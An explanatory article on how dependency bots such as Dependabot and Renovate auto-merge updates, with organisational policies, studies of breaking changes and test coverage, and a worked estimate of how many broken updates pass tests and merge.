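# Auto-merged dependency updates and what they suggest for coding agents that merge their own changes

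## How dependency bots work and how an update merges itself

A dependency bot is a program that tracks the outside software a project uses and proposes an update when a newer version comes out. GitHub's Dependabot and Mend's Renovate are two of the best known. By default, a person decides whether to accept each proposal. Many teams have dropped that step for some kinds of update. They write a rule, and a proposal that fits the rule and passes the project's automated tests goes into the code without anyone approving it. Programmers call this auto-merge.

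### Packages, versions and checks

A dependency is a software package that other people write and that a project installs and uses, such as a web framework, a library for handling dates or a testing tool. The project lists its direct dependencies in a version file (`package.json` in a JavaScript project), and a package manager such as npm fetches them from a public registry, along with the packages they need in turn, which are the project's indirect dependencies. *Keep your dependencies secure and up-to-date with GitHub and Dependabot*, by Dependabot's co-founder (greystiel, 2019), gives averages for the applications that the bot monitored. JavaScript applications had 30 direct dependencies and 712 indirect ones, while Python applications had 35 and 33. The figures are old and cover one product's users, but they give an idea of the scale.

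A version file often accepts a range of versions, so the same project can install different code on different days. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package the project installs, direct and indirect.

Most bots' rules rely on semantic versioning, a convention for numbering releases as major.minor.patch. If a package is at version 4.2.1, then 4.2.2 would be a patch release, which should only fix bugs. Version 4.3.0 would be a minor release, which should add features without breaking code that already uses the package. Only a major release, such as 5.0.0, should break existing code. The convention allows any release below 1.0.0 to do so. The package's publisher picks the number and may label a release incorrectly.

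A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which stores a project's code and its history. It shows the lines the change would remove and add, and people can comment on it before anyone merges it into the base branch, the main line of code. Checks are automated jobs that run on the proposed change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). One check might build the software, another might run its tests, and a third might run a linter, a tool that looks for style problems and likely mistakes.

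### From Greenkeeper to the built-in Dependabot

According to Greenkeeper, a service that began as a side project of Stephan Bönnemann and Christoph Witzko, the pair first showed a bot of this kind at a JavaScript conference in 2015. Neighbourhoodie (2020), the Berlin firm that later ran Greenkeeper, acknowledged that other services had automated some of the work earlier, but claimed that Greenkeeper was the first to put each update into a pull request, where programmers already reviewed code. Later bots also used pull requests.

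Renovate was first released in January 2017. In an early interview, SurviveJS's *renovate*, its author, Rhys Arkins, said he had lost half a day to a browser bug that a newer version of one of his dependencies had already fixed. Even then, Renovate could merge updates automatically once their tests passed, under a policy such as minor releases only or development tools only. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan, 2024) dates Dependabot's launch to 26 May 2017 and GitHub's purchase of it to 23 May 2019. WhiteSource, now named Mend, took over Renovate in November 2019 (WhiteSource, 2019). Greenkeeper closed in June 2020.

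GitHub then rebuilt Dependabot as part of its own platform. At first the built-in version offered only security updates, which replace package versions that have known vulnerabilities. In June 2020, GitHub added version updates, which follow new releases whether or not the old version has a known flaw (*Keep all your packages up to date with Dependabot*, 2020). Version updates left beta in March 2021, and the older app, by then called Dependabot Preview, shut down on 3 August 2021.

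Dependabot reached one million merged pull requests in July 2019, according to GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* (2019), and by April 2021 the count for Preview had passed seven million. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,823 active GitHub projects and found that the median project had received 204 pull requests from the built-in Dependabot by February 2022. The sample leans towards heavy users, since a project needed at least ten merged Dependabot pull requests to be included. Still, a load that size is a reason a team might want a rule to do the merging.

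### One update, from release to merge

Suppose a project uses version 4.2.1 of a library, and the library's maintainers publish 4.2.2 to the registry. On its next scheduled run, the bot compares the project's version file with the registry and finds that the project is a version behind. The bot may wait before acting. By default, Dependabot doesn't propose a version update until the release is three days old.

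The bot then creates a branch, a separate copy of the code that it can change without affecting the main one. It updates the version number in the version file, updates the lockfile to match, and opens a pull request from the branch. A Dependabot pull request includes the new version's release notes and changelog. It also has a badge meant to show the share of projects whose tests passed with the same update, but Rombaut and colleagues found that most of the updates they studied had fewer than five usable test results, too few for Dependabot to give a figure.

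Opening the pull request starts the checks. They install version 4.2.2 and run the project's tests against it, so the new code runs on the project's build machines before the merge. If a test fails, the pull request stays open and a person has to look at it.

GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* describes the usual process once the checks pass. The user confirms that the tests passed, reads the changelog and release notes, and merges the update. Under auto-merge, a rule decides whether to merge instead of the user. A typical rule requires that the bot be the author of the pull request and that the update belong to a class the team has chosen to let through, such as patch releases. If the update meets both conditions and passes the checks, it merges into the base branch, and the next build of the software includes the new version. The rule relies only on metadata and test results, without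 examining the code in the package.

When several updates are open at once, merging one may cause conflicts in the others, because they all edit the same lockfile. Renovate then rebuilds the remaining branches on the new base, which restarts their checks, and it merges only one branch per run. A queue of updates can therefore take hours to clear, but every branch that Renovate merges itself is up to date with the current code.

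### Renovate's automerge setting

Renovate has auto-merge built in, and a team turns it on in the bot's configuration file. Renovate's documentation includes this short rule for updates that should not break anything:

```json
{
  "packageRules": [
    {
      "matchUpdateTypes": ["minor", "patch"],
      "matchCurrentVersion": "!/^0/",
      "automerge": true
    }
  ]
}
```

The first condition selects minor and patch releases. The second excludes any package whose current version is below 1.0.0, because the exclamation mark in its pattern means "not" and `^0` means "begins with 0". The last line makes Renovate merge any update that meets both conditions. Under this rule, an update from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2 or 4.3.0 merges automatically. An update to 5.0.0 waits for a person, as does one from 0.9.3 to 0.9.4, even though the latter is nominally a patch.

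The rule names no packages, so it covers both a formatting tool that only developers run and a library that handles customers' passwords. It also covers packages the project adds later. A team can narrow the rule by adding conditions on package names or the type of dependency.

Renovate can merge an update in two ways. By default, it opens a pull request and merges that, which leaves a page where people can see what happened. With the setting `automergeType=branch`, it creates a branch, waits for the tests, and opens a pull request only if they fail. If they pass, it pushes a commit straight to the base branch, and that commit in the project's history is the only trace of the update. Renovate's maintainers recommend this mode to teams that want fewer notifications, and they describe passing updates under it as essentially "silent".

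Even in pull-request mode, people hear less about these changes, because Renovate assigns reviewers to a pull request it is set to merge itself only if the tests fail. Some repositories require an approving review before any merge, which would stop the bot from merging. On GitHub, a team can exempt Renovate from that requirement or install a helper app, `renovate-approve`, which marks the bot's auto-merging pull requests as approved, so the project's records show an approval that no person gave.

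By default, Renovate will not merge without passing checks, so a project with no tests gets no auto-merge unless its owner sets `ignoreTests` to true. On GitHub, however, Renovate normally speeds up merging by using GitHub's own auto-merge function, which waits only for the checks that the repository's settings list as required. Renovate's maintainers warn that if a team turns on the requirement for passing checks but doesn't select any checks, GitHub may merge pull requests whose tests are failing.

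### Dependabot and GitHub's auto-merge

The built-in Dependabot has no auto-merge setting. Dependabot Preview had one, but GitHub removed it in the move to the built-in version. In *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!* (April 2021), GitHub wrote, "We always recommend verifying your dependencies before merging them", and said auto-merge would therefore remain unsupported for the foreseeable future. A user's web page, *No Auto Merge* (2021), reproduces a reply with a more specific worry, that auto-merge could quickly spread a malicious package across the ecosystem. The reply is unsigned and the page is not GitHub's, so it is weak evidence of what the company thought.

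In the same announcement, GitHub suggested that users who had vetted their dependencies, or who used only internal ones, could merge updates automatically by adding a third-party app or writing a workflow. A workflow is a script that GitHub Actions, the platform's automation service, runs in response to events in a repository. GitHub's documentation now includes a sample workflow for merging updates automatically.

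The sample runs whenever a pull request opens or changes. It first checks that the author's account is `dependabot[bot]` and that the repository is the one the script belongs to, which keeps copies of the repository from running it. The second step extracts the package's name, whether the software needs the package in production or only during development, and whether the release is major, minor or patch. The third step compares these details with the team's rule. The sample's rule is much narrower than the one in the Renovate example, since it allows only patch releases of one named package. If the update fits the rule, the script runs `gh pr merge --auto`.

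That command turns on GitHub's auto-merge for the pull request, and GitHub merges it once the branch's required checks have passed and the required approvals have been given. As with Renovate, the repository's owner must have marked the checks as required, which GitHub advises users of the workflow to do. If the branch also requires an approving review, another sample workflow can supply the approval.

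The repository of the Ruby programming language adapts this pattern. Its workflow, *Dependabot auto-merge*, tests the author and the repository in the same way, but then waits for a named group of checks to finish before it goes on to the merge. A comment at the top of the file gives another project's workflow as its origin, so merge rules can spread between projects by copying. In *Automatically merging dependabot PRs*, an engineer who tried the Dependabot set-up to reduce the work of security fixes reports that it worked well, particularly for teams whose tests can block a bad change.

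Older guides may mention a simpler method, commenting "@dependabot merge" on the pull request. In October 2025 GitHub announced that it would retire this command and several others to reduce confusion and move users to its ordinary merge tools. Support ended on 27 January 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Scripts that post this comment need replacing, but the workflow with `gh pr merge --auto` is unaffected.

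### The visible change and the code it admits

In most pull requests, a reviewer who reads every changed line has read all the new code that will run. A dependency update is different because its changed lines are an instruction to fetch code from somewhere else. One of greystiel's examples is a pull request that updates Rails, a large web framework, from 5.2.1 to 5.2.1.1. The edit changes only a couple of characters in the version file, but the project then runs a new release of Rails, and none of that release's code appears in the changed lines.

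The release notes are limited evidence of what an update changes, because the package's publishers usually write them. To see what the new version does, a reviewer has to leave the pull request, find the package's source and compare the two releases. Some references are even less informative than a version number. For example, GitHub's sample workflow uses a 40-character commit identifier to specify the tool that extracts information about the update, and a bot that updates such a reference replaces one opaque string with another.

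The exception is projects that keep full copies of their dependencies in their own repository, a practice called vendoring. When Dependabot updates a vendored package, it replaces the copy, so the new code appears in the pull request, though perhaps more of it than most people would read.

Renovate offers a job called lockfile maintenance, which leaves the version file alone and rebuilds the whole lockfile with the latest versions that the declared ranges allow. In greystiel's average JavaScript application, that could update up to 742 packages, 712 of which are indirect dependencies. Renovate's maintainers call this probably the lowest-risk type of update to auto-merge. That is a reasonable judgement about breakage, because every new version falls within a range that some package has declared acceptable. It is less reassuring about who wrote the code, since a single unread merge may bring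 in new releases from hundreds of publishers.

How much a human approval adds depends on what the person does before approving. Greystiel said in 2019 that a typical Ruby project received two updates a week, that 94 per cent of them broke nothing, and that the user could "just click 'merge'" for those. Nearform, a software consultancy that published its own merging tool, wrote without offering data that most developers would accept such updates with little or no review, and that its tool would essentially automate the habit. Renovate's maintainers make a similar assumption when they advise enabling auto-merge wherever the user would select "merge" anyway and keeping it off where the user wants to read the changelog or the code.

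The Renovate project follows that advice itself. In *The first 100 days as a Renovate maintainer* (2026), one of its three maintainers counted 735 contributions from the project's own bot over roughly a hundred days, compared with 314 from people. None of the maintainers works on the project full time. The project automatically approves and merges pull requests that update dependencies, without human review, if the external packages are at least seven days old. The team uses pull requests rather than the silent branch mode so that it can see what comes in and act on a failing build. The maintainer wrote that without auto-merge, the team would probably never get through all the updates on top of its users' contributions.

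## Which updates teams merge without review

Renovate's maintainers suggest that teams choose which updates to auto-merge based on users' existing habits. An older guide, *Automerge configuration and troubleshooting*, suggests automating updates where users "would just click Merge anyway". *Noise Reduction*, which gives the current advice, goes a little further and says that anyone who merges a Renovate pull request without testing it by hand should consider automating that kind of update.

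On this view, a team loses nothing by automating, because the person was only clicking a button. But the advice uses the team's current habits as the standard. If people have been approving updates they should have read, the rule will keep merging such updates unread, only faster. Most published policies instead use a list of update classes, which are groups of updates that a merge rule treats alike.

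### The usual classes and the reasons for them

The rules mostly let through patch and minor releases, on the condition that publishers follow semantic versioning, as Renovate's maintainers mention. Including minor releases as well as patches greatly increases the volume. LinearB's *Bot Automation Report* puts patch releases at about 41 per cent of Dependabot's pull requests, minor releases at 43 per cent and major ones at 18 per cent (the published shares add up to slightly more than 100). Although LinearB sells software for automating such approvals, it recommends automatic merging only for patches, and automatic approval for minor releases.

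Mend, which owns Renovate, documents a stricter variant that merges a minor or patch release only if its "merge confidence" rating is high or very high. Rombaut and colleagues write that the rating draws on test results and on how widely other users have adopted the release.

Renovate's maintainers recommend auto-merge more readily for development tools than for production dependencies, where they want good test coverage first. One of their examples is a linter. If the new version accepts the project's code, there is nothing left to do. If it rejects the code, the check fails and the update waits for someone to fix the problem. This argument covers breakage but not malicious code, because programmers and build machines run the tool even though the product's users never do.

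Type definitions, which describe a library's functions so that an editor or compiler can catch mistakes in their use, usually fall into the same class. In He and colleagues' data, the five packages that Dependabot updated most often were all npm development tools. Together they accounted for about 14 per cent of the bot's pull requests, and the type definitions for Node.js had the most, with 29,352. Some developers would rather update such tools less often, and merging the updates silently doesn't make them less frequent.

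Renovate's maintainers rate lockfile refreshes the safest class of update, but a software team at the Office of the Public Guardian, the British agency that registers powers of attorney, proposed not using them at all in its *Dependency auto-merge policy* (2023). The team wanted an indirect dependency to change only when a direct dependency required the change or when the indirect dependency had a vulnerability to fix. A refresh would also have bypassed the team's rule that a release must be three days old before the bot proposes it.

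A version pin is often a digest, a long string computed from the code itself, because a label such as "v4" can later be moved to different code. Replacing a label with the digest of the code it currently points to doesn't change what runs. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* counts such pinning among the "most uncontroversial changes". Moving an existing pin to a new digest is riskier because it brings in new code.

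Teams can justify merging updates to their company's own packages without review because colleagues had a chance to review the code before releasing it. Stakater's *How to automate upgrading dependencies* gives a rule for auto-merging updates to the company's documentation images (ready-to-run bundles of software), which the bot recognises by "-docs" in their names. A later check can also justify auto-merge. In GitLab's *chore: enable renovate automerge*, an engineer supported auto-merge for a tool called runwayctl, arguing that nothing would reach production until the projects using the tool moved to its new version. One of the company's test projects would also receive the updates before any other user.

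Under most policies, people decide whether to merge major releases, because these often require changes to the project's own code. The company d-centralize applies the same rule to minor releases below 1.0.0. According to its *Helper bots*, Renovate merges patch updates and other minor updates that pass their checks. A second bot handles the harder updates by reviewing compatibility and adding commits that adapt the code, but it merges only after a maintainer approves. Two other bots write their own fixes and never merge.

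### Security fixes

A security update replaces a dependency version that has a known vulnerability, so delaying it leaves the project exposed for longer. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) studied 13,003 of these updates from a sample of 2,904 JavaScript projects and recommended auto-merging them. The data ran from June 2017 to April 2020, when the older Dependabot still had its own auto-merge setting. Projects merged 65.42 per cent of the updates, with a median wait of one day. They refused few of the rest. A newer pull request had replaced about half of the unmerged updates, and somebody had already made another 30 per cent by hand.

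The researchers then used logistic regression to distinguish merges that took up to four days from the slowest quarter. Auto-merge had a coefficient of 1.32, meaning the odds of a fast merge were about 3.7 times as high with it on, holding the other factors in the model constant. This doesn't show how much of the speed came from auto-merge itself, because teams with reliable tests may be more likely to turn it on and may also merge faster without it.

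Neither the severity of the vulnerability nor the type of release (major, minor or patch) was significantly associated with how quickly projects acted, even though merge rules rely on these distinctions. Dependabot chooses the nearest safe version, which may explain part of this if it kept large version jumps rare.

Alfadel and colleagues also argued that security updates seldom break anything, citing the 3.2 per cent of unmerged pull requests that someone closed after a test failure. That figure leaves out failures that a developer fixed before merging, so it isn't the failure rate for security updates in general.

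He et al. found that projects merged security updates more slowly than other updates, the reverse of what they had expected. The mean time to merge was 1.76 days for ordinary updates. For security updates, it was 3.45 days in projects that had configured Dependabot's version updates and 8.15 days in projects that had not. Most developers in their survey said they gave security fixes priority, but one wanted the bot to ignore vulnerabilities in development tools never used in production.

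### Cambridge's three levels

The University of Cambridge's DevOps division runs Renovate for its own projects, and University of Cambridge's *GitLab Renovatebot* describes the service as being at an early stage and closed to the wider university. The projects are on GitLab, a code-hosting platform similar to GitHub, where a pull request is a "merge request". Each project has one of three auto-merge levels:

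- "Gentle" is for teams with low confidence in their automated tests and deployment. It merges digest pinning, lockfile refreshes and patch releases.
- "Moderate" is for teams with moderate confidence. It merges everything in the gentle level and adds minor releases.
- "Disabled" turns auto-merge off for one repository.

The default has been "moderate" since 10 August 2026, so a project whose owners do nothing now merges minor releases automatically. Neither merging level includes major releases.

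The division asks teams to choose a level by their confidence in their tests, not by the updates it covers, because the division may change those lists as it refines its strategy. A team that accepts a level therefore lets whoever maintains the shared configuration choose the classes of updates, including any added later.

A team that opts out should record why. The division's sample explanation describes a project that has minimal test coverage and no staging environment (a copy of the live system for trying out changes), and that staff deploy by hand to local servers. Few tests could catch a bad update before the merge, and staff have nowhere to try it before it reaches users. The explanation also says the team should reconsider opting out once it has integration tests, which check whether the parts of a system work together.

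A team can also try to opt out and fail. The division's "disabled" setting works only if it comes after the shared configuration in the project's file. Renovate's built-in setting for disabling auto-merge doesn't work here, because the division's rules for individual update types override it. A team that used the built-in setting could believe it had opted out while the bot kept merging updates.

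The division's GitLab setup requires approval from someone other than the author before any merge. University of Cambridge's *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests* explains that a second bot, triagebot, meets this requirement by acting as a "basic reviewer". Triagebot approves a merge request if Renovate both opened it and scheduled the merge. It withholds approval if anyone else scheduled the merge, and GitLab cancels the approval if someone pushes further changes. These conditions protect against people merging their own changes through the automatic route, but they don't assess the new package.

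Triagebot approves updates only during the working day, Monday to Friday, so that someone is more likely to be able to reverse a bad one. The University of Cambridge's *How to get started with renovatebot* says that from 13 October 2026 most new releases must also wait three days before Renovate proposes them, though the university's own packages are exempt. The division defends auto-merge much as Renovate does, arguing that scheduling a merge automatically is "no scarier than clicking that button", which its teams often do themselves.

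### Who is responsible for the merge

*Automated dependency updates*, guidance from HMCTS, the courts and tribunals service for England and Wales, provides two auto-merge configurations for teams to choose between based on their test coverage. A helper app approves the pull requests, but some repositories also have a code-owners file, which lists the people who must review changes to particular files. That requirement blocks automatic merging, so the guidance recommends taking the dependency files off the list.

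The Office of the Public Guardian's 2023 policy was to merge patch and minor releases automatically in any repository with adequate tests. The team reasoned that once its tests passed, it wouldn't reasonably expect anyone to test further. Where coverage was uneven, it planned to split updates by directory or programming language, so that updates to the well-tested parts could merge automatically and people would handle the rest.

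A year later, the Office of the Public Guardian's *ADR-011 Patching Expectations* (2024), written for all its teams, recommended against auto-merge. Its objections were that nobody would be responsible for a given merge, which conflicted with the organisation's principle of "owning it out to production", and that merges might happen on bank holidays or at night. Cambridge's working-hours rule addresses the timing but not the ownership. The 2024 guidance accepts a slower pace, asking teams to merge patch and minor updates within three to four weeks. Both documents have the status "proposed", so they show how people in the organisation reasoned but not what its teams went on to do.

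### How much teams merged, and how fast

The main measurement of actual practice is He and colleagues' study of 502,752 regular Dependabot pull requests, those replacing a version with no known vulnerability. Projects merged 70.13 per cent of them, and the median time to merge was 0.18 days, or a little over four hours.

Third-party auto-merge tools, such as a workflow or an app, merged 8.17 per cent of pull requests. The paper gives this figure in a passage about why projects give up Dependabot, and does not explain how the researchers identified these merges or what total the percentage refers to. If it is a share of all the pull requests in the study, it equals just under 12 per cent of the merged ones. The figure probably understates auto-merge among bot users in general, because the built-in Dependabot had no auto-merge setting and the study left out Renovate, which had one. Of the 206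 projects that had dropped Dependabot, 122 moved to Renovate. Only 27 of the 206 gave reasons for leaving, and three of those mentioned the lack of auto-merge.

More recent work offers little to replace the 8.17 per cent figure. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) still cites it. Their own count measures use of the bot, and found a Dependabot configuration file in 1,529 of 9,165 highly starred repositories, about one in six.

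*Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) gives newer merge rates for the community around Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis. Developers there merged 68.61 per cent of 790 Dependabot pull requests and 88.74 per cent of those that people wrote. The median times were similar, at 0.33 and 0.29 days respectively. These figures don't separate automatic merges from manual ones.

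A study that counts only bots' pull requests covers mostly the fastest updates. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced how security fixes reached projects in Maven, the main package system for Java. Updates that bots opened took 9.0 days to reach a project, and those that developers opened took 89.0. But bots opened only 69 of the 171 pull requests and issues in the sample, and about 42 per cent of all adoptions had no linked pull request or issue.

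### What review adds when the tests have passed

Auto-merge accounted for only 8.17 per cent, so people must have handled most of the other merges, many of them within hours. He and colleagues asked developers how they did it and received 131 replies to 1,226 delivered invitations. 65.2 per cent strongly agreed that they respond fast to a Dependabot pull request that "can be safely merged", and another 19.7 per cent agreed. The researchers take this to mean that developers merge quickly when the tests pass and update by hand when they don't. One respondent wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests".

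The question didn't define "safely" or ask whether people read anything before merging, so the researchers' interpretation is plausible but not certain. The merge records give it some support. Developers merged 80.30 per cent of pull requests when Dependabot's badge for other projects' test results showed a score of 100 per cent, compared with 30.20 per cent when the score was below 80 per cent. However, scores were available for only 3.4 per cent of pull requests, and an update that fails elsewhere is also likely to fail a project's own tests, which could explain some of the difference.

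Dependabot failed to supply release notes for 24.8 per cent of the pull requests, so reviewers of those had to look elsewhere even for the publisher's account of the changes. One respondent described merging around 60 updates a day, a rate that leaves little time to inspect the code. The respondent did not know whether attackers had published some of those updates, and wished that an authority would check releases and mark them as secure.

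Unlike a rule, a person may know that the tests miss an important feature, try the product by hand, or hold an update back because a release is due the next day. A person can also answer for the result, which was the concern in the Public Guardian's guidance. The available studies don't measure how often people do any of this. In the Galaxy study, pull requests with a requested reviewer were merged at almost the same rate as those without one (86.77 against 86.26 per cent), but their median time to merge was longer (0.64 days against 0.28). Most of those pull requests came from people, and merge rates don't measure how many mistakes reviewers corrected before the merge.

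When asked an open question about which features they most wanted, 19 of the 84 respondents whose answers the researchers could classify asked for auto-merge. Only grouped updates and support for more package managers were more popular. One respondent called auto-merge "something that basically already happens when I merge such PRs", but conceded that it might be somewhat dangerous. Others used Dependabot only for notifications and made every update themselves.

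He and colleagues sided with those who wanted more autonomy for Dependabot, arguing that it should be able to merge passing updates in projects whose developers trust their tests to detect incompatible changes. GitHub worried about spreading malicious packages. He and colleagues replied that individual developers lack the time and expertise to vet releases, and that the registries should do it. This is a fair description of what most developers can manage, but relying on registries makes the safety of an automatic merge depend on whether a registry catches a bad release before the bot picks it up.

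### From Greenkeeper to shorter lags

Developers were less receptive to Greenkeeper, an earlier bot. In 2017 Mirhosseini and Parnin found that projects using it updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without such a tool, but developers merged only 32 per cent of its pull requests. According to He and colleagues' summary of the study, people became suspicious of the bot after an update broke their code, and began to ignore it when it sent too many notifications. Tanaka and colleagues report that developers surveyed in the study were mainly concerned about breaking changes, the difficulty of understanding what an update would do, and the effort of adapting their code.

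The rise in the merge rate from 32 to 70 per cent is poor evidence of growing trust, because the later study only included projects with at least ten merged pull requests. This excluded teams that had tried Dependabot and ignored it. A bot can also be useful despite a low merge rate, since a developer may learn of a new release from a pull request and then make the update by hand.

He et al. assessed the benefits of Dependabot by measuring technical lag, which they defined as the time between the release of the version in use and the release of the latest version, averaged over a project's direct dependencies. A project with three dependencies that are 0, 30 and 60 days behind has a lag of 30 days. In the 90 days after adoption, the mean lag across 613 npm projects fell from 48.99 to 25.38 days, and the median fell from 13.96 to 3.62 days. The share of projects with no lag rose from 25.9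 to 35.7 per cent.

Mean lag had already fallen by about as much in the 90 days before adoption, from 73.68 to 48.99 days. To separate the bot's effect from this trend, the researchers fitted a regression to measurements taken every 15 days and looked for a sudden change at adoption. They estimated a statistically significant drop of about 31 days. The histories of individual projects also suggest that the earlier decline doesn't fully explain the drop, since lag had been growing in 303 of the 613 projects before adoption and then shrank in 220 of those.

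But He and colleagues had no comparison group of similar projects without the bot. A team that installs Dependabot has probably just decided to take updates more seriously, so it may have cleared its backlog at the same time. They also didn't compare projects that used auto-merge with projects where people merged the updates, so the shorter lag is evidence that automatic proposals help, but it doesn't show how much automatic merging adds.

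## What passing tests show, and updates that broke software

Auto-merge relies on the version number, which reflects the publisher's judgement of whether an update is compatible, and on checks that show whether the project still builds and passes its tests. Either can be wrong about compatibility, and much of the research on how often this happens uses Java projects, where tools can compare two compiled versions of a package and list the incompatible differences.

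### Breaking changes in minor and patch releases

A change to a package is breaking if it can stop code that already uses the package from working. Removing a function can do this, and so can adding one. In April 2013, version 3.1.0 of JavaServlet, a library for web applications, added a method to a list that certain classes must implement in full. A class in the Spring framework's testing tools had been written for the older list and no longer worked with the new version. Version 3.1.0 was numbered as a minor release, so it should have been safe.

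Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017) measured how common breaking changes were in Maven Central, the main public registry for Java packages, using its contents up to July 2011. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work on the same data with a more accurate tool and stricter selection, then extended it to 2018, which gave 119,879 pairs of successive releases. The table gives the percentage of releases of each type that contained at least one breaking change.

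| Type of release | Raemaekers and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.9 | 72.7 | 61.8 |
| Minor | 35.7 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| Patch | 23.8 | 24.2 | 14.6 |
| Below 1.0.0 | not counted | 39.3 | 26.7 |

In the 2017 study, minor releases broke compatibility as often as major ones, so users could learn almost nothing from the distinction. The repeat study by Ochoa and colleagues found a clear difference, partly because of its methods. The earlier study used a tool, clirr, that could not detect some kinds of breaking change and got others wrong. It also counted packages that nobody else used, whereas Ochoa and colleagues kept only those with at least one outside user. They ignored changes to parts of a package that its developers had marked as experimental or internal. They also allowed for maintenance releases. Version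 2.4 of a package may come out after 3.0, for example, and a comparison by date would treat it as an update to 3.0.

The lower rates in the last column reflect a larger and later set of releases. Between 2005 and 2018, the share of releases with a breaking change fell from 84.4 to 30.1 per cent for minor releases and from 59.7 to 9.6 per cent for patch releases. The first formal specification of semantic versioning appeared in 2009, so many publishers of the older releases were not breaking a rule they knew.

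Ochoa and colleagues conclude that 83.4 per cent of releases followed semantic versioning. But that figure includes major releases and releases below 1.0.0, which can break compatibility and still comply. Among minor and patch releases, which merge rules usually let through, 20.1 per cent contained a breaking change.

Most of these changes do no harm to a given project, because the project doesn't use the part that changed. When Ochoa and colleagues checked a random sample of projects against the next release of a package they used, patch releases would have broken 5.0 per cent of them and minor releases 7.8 per cent. The figure was 11.7 per cent for major releases and 16.8 per cent for releases below 1.0.0. These results support excluding packages below 1.0.0, as Renovate's sample rule does. They also suggest that minor releases are safer than major ones by less than the convention implies.

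*Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) found a higher rate. It examined 18,415 Java packages and projects by updating their outdated dependencies, and 11.58 per cent of the updates contained breaking changes that affected the project. Some of those dependencies may have been several releases behind, which would make their updates larger than the ones a bot usually proposes.

Ochoa and colleagues counted only changes that stop compiled code from linking. If a function keeps its name and inputs but starts to return a different answer, they count the release as compatible. They cite a study by Mostafa and others that found changes in behaviour in 76.5 per cent of the releases it examined, though many such changes are intended and harmless. The results may also not apply to other languages. In He and colleagues' data, 64.9 per cent of Dependabot's pull requests updated npm packages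 for JavaScript and only 3.9 per cent updated Maven packages. JavaScript doesn't require a compilation step that would reveal a missing function before the program runs, so a project's tests matter more there.

### What a test suite catches

Some projects run few or no checks on updates. Rombaut and colleagues found that only 38 per cent of the Dependabot pull requests they collected had any checks configured. They sorted the checks by name and classed 11.2 per cent of them as "useless" for judging an update, such as a job that adds a label to the pull request. About 1 per cent of the pull requests that counted towards Dependabot's compatibility score had only such checks, and 94 per cent of those pull requests passed.

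*Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* (Hejderup and Gousios, 2021) studied 521 Java projects at the better end of the range, all of which displayed a badge for automated testing or code quality and worked with the researchers' measuring tools. The researchers listed the calls from each project's code to its dependencies, then recorded which of those calls the tests made. In the median project, the tests covered 58 per cent of the calls to direct dependencies, but only about a fifth of calls when indirect dependencies were included. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the lists include some calls that never happen in practice.

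The second part of the study checked whether a project's tests would catch a fault in a dependency. In 262 projects, the researchers found the dependency functions that the tests ran and made small changes to them, one at a time, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", "and" with "or", or a value with zero. This produced 1,122,420 altered copies, each standing in for a faulty new release. They then ran the project's tests and counted a fault as caught if a test failed.

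On average, tests caught 47 per cent of the faults in direct dependencies and 35 per cent of those in indirect ones. But projects varied widely, and in a quarter of them tests caught at least 80 per cent of the faults in direct dependencies. A team with a strong test suite therefore has reason to trust it more than these averages would justify.

The tests ran all the code that contained planted faults but still missed some of the faults. A test catches a fault only if the fault changes something that the test compares with an expected result. For example, a test that calls a function to format a report and confirms only that some text comes back would pass even if the totals in the report were wrong.

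A fault in an indirect dependency passes through at least one other package before it reaches the project. In an example from the paper, a project calls a function in one package, which calls a function in a second. An update makes the second function return 1 instead of 0, so the first returns 0 instead of 1. Neither the project's own code nor the package it calls directly has changed. Only a test that checks the final value would detect the fault.

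These detection rates apply only to code that the tests run, because tests can't catch faults in code they never reach. If a suite reaches 55 per cent of a project's calls to direct dependencies, which was the mean, and catches 47 per cent of the faults there, it would catch roughly 26 per cent of faults overall. This is only a rough estimate because it multiplies two averages from different sets of projects.

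Planted faults are also an imperfect substitute for real ones, as Hejderup and Gousios acknowledge. The 47 per cent figure may be too low for two reasons. A planted fault alters one small expression, whereas a real release may change hundreds of lines, which gives the tests more chances to fail. Many real breaks are missing functions, which often stop the project from building before any test runs. But the figure may instead be too high, because a real release has usually passed its publisher's own tests, which would have removed many crude mistakes and left the ones that are harder to notice.

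### A worked example with 300 updates

Suppose a bot proposes 300 updates to a project, close to the average of 305 in He and colleagues' sample, and 2 per cent of them, or six, would break it. Suppose also that the tests catch 47 per cent of breaks and never fail for any other reason, and that every passing update merges automatically. The tests would then stop 6 × 0.47 ≈ 2.8 of the breaking updates, and the other three or so would merge.

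The same assumptions give the chance that an update is broken even though its tests passed. If *p* is the share of updates that would break the project and *d* is the share of breaks that the tests catch, that chance is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at 0.02 and *d* at 0.47, this is 0.0106 / 0.9906, or about 1.1 per cent. The chance was 2 per cent before the tests ran, so a pass from a suite of this quality cuts the risk roughly in half.

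The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At the 5.0 per cent that Ochoa and colleagues found for patch releases, 15 of the 300 updates would break the project and about eight would merge. Eight is probably too high, because a build often catches the kind of break they counted. If all six breaks in the original example were in indirect dependencies, where tests caught 35 per cent of faults, about four would merge. If tests caught only 26 per cent, the rough figure for all code, tested or not, four or five would merge.

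A person who merges whenever the tests pass would let through the same three.

### Real updates that broke projects

Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real Dependabot pull requests over two weeks in April 2020. For each, they compared the package's old and new source code, traced how the project used the changed parts, and posted their assessment for the maintainers to correct. They judged 15 updates safe and four unsafe. The other three were for packages the project listed but never used. The project's tests passed for three of the four unsafe updates.

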